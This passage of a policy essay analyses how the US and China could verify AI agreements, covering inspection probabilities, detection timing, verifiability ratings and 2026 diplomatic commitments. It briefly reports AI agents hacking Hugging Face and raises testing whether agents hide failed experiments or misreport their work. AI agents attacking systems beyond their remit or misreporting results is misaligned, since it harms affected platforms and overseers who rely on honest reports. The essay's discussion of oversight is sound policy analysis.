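B can work out roughly how likely detection must be if it is willing to estimate what A would gain and lose. Call the chance of detection p, A's gain from undetected cheating G, and its loss if caught L. The condition that applied to random checks of declarations, p × L > (1 − p) × G, can be rearranged:

p > G / (G + L)

If the gain and the loss are equal, B needs more than a 50% chance of catching A. If the gain is four times the loss, B needs more than an 80% chance. In the invented test-ban example, seven inspections would deter a state that stood to gain up to 1.2 times what it could lose, and three would deter it only if the gain was less than 0.4 times the loss. To choose between seven inspections and three, Washington would have had to judge how much secret tests were worth to Moscow.

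B can also raise the penalty. If the gain is four times the loss, doubling the loss lowers the required chance of detection from 80% to 67%.

This model leaves out false alarms. If B wrongly punishes an honest A with probability f, the condition becomes:

p > (G + f × L) / (G + L)

A 10% false-alarm rate raises the 80% threshold to 82% and the 50% threshold to 55%. The political harm may be greater, since a government wrongly punished twice may leave the agreement.

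In the model, detection is also all or nothing, whereas real evidence accumulates. If three independent methods each have a 40% chance of exposing a violation, there is a 78% chance that at least one will. In practice the methods won't be fully independent, because a small, loyal team that leaks nothing to informants will probably also be good at hiding from inspectors. Still, B can act on partial evidence by asking for an explanation or choosing where to inspect next.

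A's gain from cheating also varies. If A's leaders fear that a badly reviewed successor could escape their control, cheating is worth less to them, and B can accept weaker checks. If a company hides the training run from its own government, B's threats against that government may not deter the company at all.

The certainty B needs also depends on how often A cheats. A regulator that routinely rubber-stamps applications gives B many chances to notice. If B has only a 20% chance of exposing each sham approval, it has an 89% chance of exposing at least one of ten. But a single hidden run, or a single sham approval for the project that matters most, may give B only one chance. B could therefore accept fairly light checks on routine approvals and demand intrusive access only for the few largest runs.

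### Catching it in time

The condition above assumes that A gains nothing if it is caught. But if B discovers the violation after the company has trained and copied the successor, A incurs the penalty but keeps the model. Daley writes that finding a run this late "provides information, not a warning". In that case, deterrence requires p × L > G, so when the gain is four times the loss, even certain detection isn't enough.

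Suppose inspectors arrive at random, on average every 60 days. The chance that at least one inspection falls within a run is:

1 − e^(−t/T)

Here t is the length of the run and T is the average gap between inspections. For a 30-day run, the chance is 39%.

| Length of run | Inspections every 60 days on average | Every 30 days | Every 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5% | 10% | 19% |
| 30 days | 39% | 63% | 88% |
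| 90 days | 78% | 95% | Over 99% |

A fixed 60-day timetable would be worse, because A could start a 30-day run just after one inspection and finish well before the next. Even random inspections may come too late. If B needs ten days to respond, an inspection is useful only if it falls in the first 20 days of a 30-day run, and the chance of that is 28%. The top row matters because a company with more than a million chips could finish a run of 10^26 operations in under three days.

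The calculations assume that inspectors always recognise a run when they see one, which is too optimistic. They also leave out the logs and sensor records that may reveal a run to inspectors who arrive too late to stop it. For short runs, B would need equipment that reports continuously. Daley would add a fast challenge procedure and penalties that increase in steps, from closer inspection to suspended market access.

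For approved runs, A and B could agree on a waiting period. If every approval took effect 30 days after A declared it, B could examine the file before training started. Honest companies in both countries would lose a month per run, which matters in a race, but they would not have to reveal anything extra about their models. The delay would not help with runs that nobody submitted for approval.

### Whether five years are available

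Harack and colleagues rated how well states could verify six kinds of agreement, both with what exists now and after five years of serious effort.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
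| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "yes" for data centres is stronger than it looks because Harack and colleagues intend their proposals to work even under four pessimistic assumptions. These are that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can do, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties may have to cover even that work in detail. Less demanding measures would be enough if conditions were easier, but the evidence on distributed training and algorithms suggests that A and B shouldn't count on that.

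However, the rating covers rules about computations, not a regulator's judgement. The four assumptions also don't cover whether states have five years. If serious work began in January 2027, it would finish at the end of 2031. Jack Clark of Anthropic thinks a model will probably have fully trained its successor by the end of 2028, three years earlier. Work on the present scale, with a workshop of about 40 people, hardly counts as serious for this purpose.

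The full system will therefore probably not be ready in time for the first AI-driven training of successor models. A and B could start with chip counts, seals and audits, which depend more on permission than on new technology, and agree on dates for adding better instruments. During the first years, B would have to accept more doubt than it would like.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

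The United States and China discussed AI at the highest level several times in 2026, including in May, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing and talked about an official AI dialogue. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued in July that an official dialogue would also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing therefore has a reason to say little in such talks, even if that insight may be a good reason for Washington to take part.

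On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) quotes Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who thinks the two sides would not need to trust each other first. They would need named contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures. Earlier direct lines have not always worked. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

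The leaders adopted the idea during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a channel for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same commitments. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

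In November, Bessent added that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, a November 2026 report of the speech, reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails. Bessent gave no start date for the incident channel, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

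Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) is vaguer. It reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but mentions no military commitment. The two governments also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

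None of these published commitments provides for verification. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, says this of the September dialogue and channel, and calls them confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding between rivals. Neither the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's description of it mentions inspections, declarations or audits.

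The United States has so far kept chip restrictions separate from the safety talks. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it left export controls out of the proposal and tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Those who favor using the controls as leverage might have offered Beijing some relief from them in return for access to its regulator.

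The steps on offer would still tell each state something about the other's officials.

| Step | Status in early December 2026 | What it could reveal about a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI risks | Agreed in September | Which risks its officials say they take seriously |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September, with no published procedure | How quickly officials learn of a failure inside a company, and whether they admit it |
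| Exchange of testing practices | Expected, according to Bessent | Whether officials understand good tests, but not whether they apply them |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Nothing |

The incident channel may prove the most informative, because outsiders can sometimes check an alert against other sources, though an absence of alerts would prove little. In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If the channel had existed, Chinese officials could have compared the US government's account with what investigators later made public. A late or misleading alert would have suggested that American officials knew too little or were unwilling to share what they knew.

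The exchange of testing practices would be more useful if each government's testers also examined the same openly published model. They could test how honestly it reports its own experiments, commit to their results before seeing the other side's, and then compare scores and explain the differences. Neither side would have to reveal a secret model, and both would find out whether the other's testers could recognise an agent that hides its failed experiments. The exercise would not show whether a minister would let those testers stop a training run.
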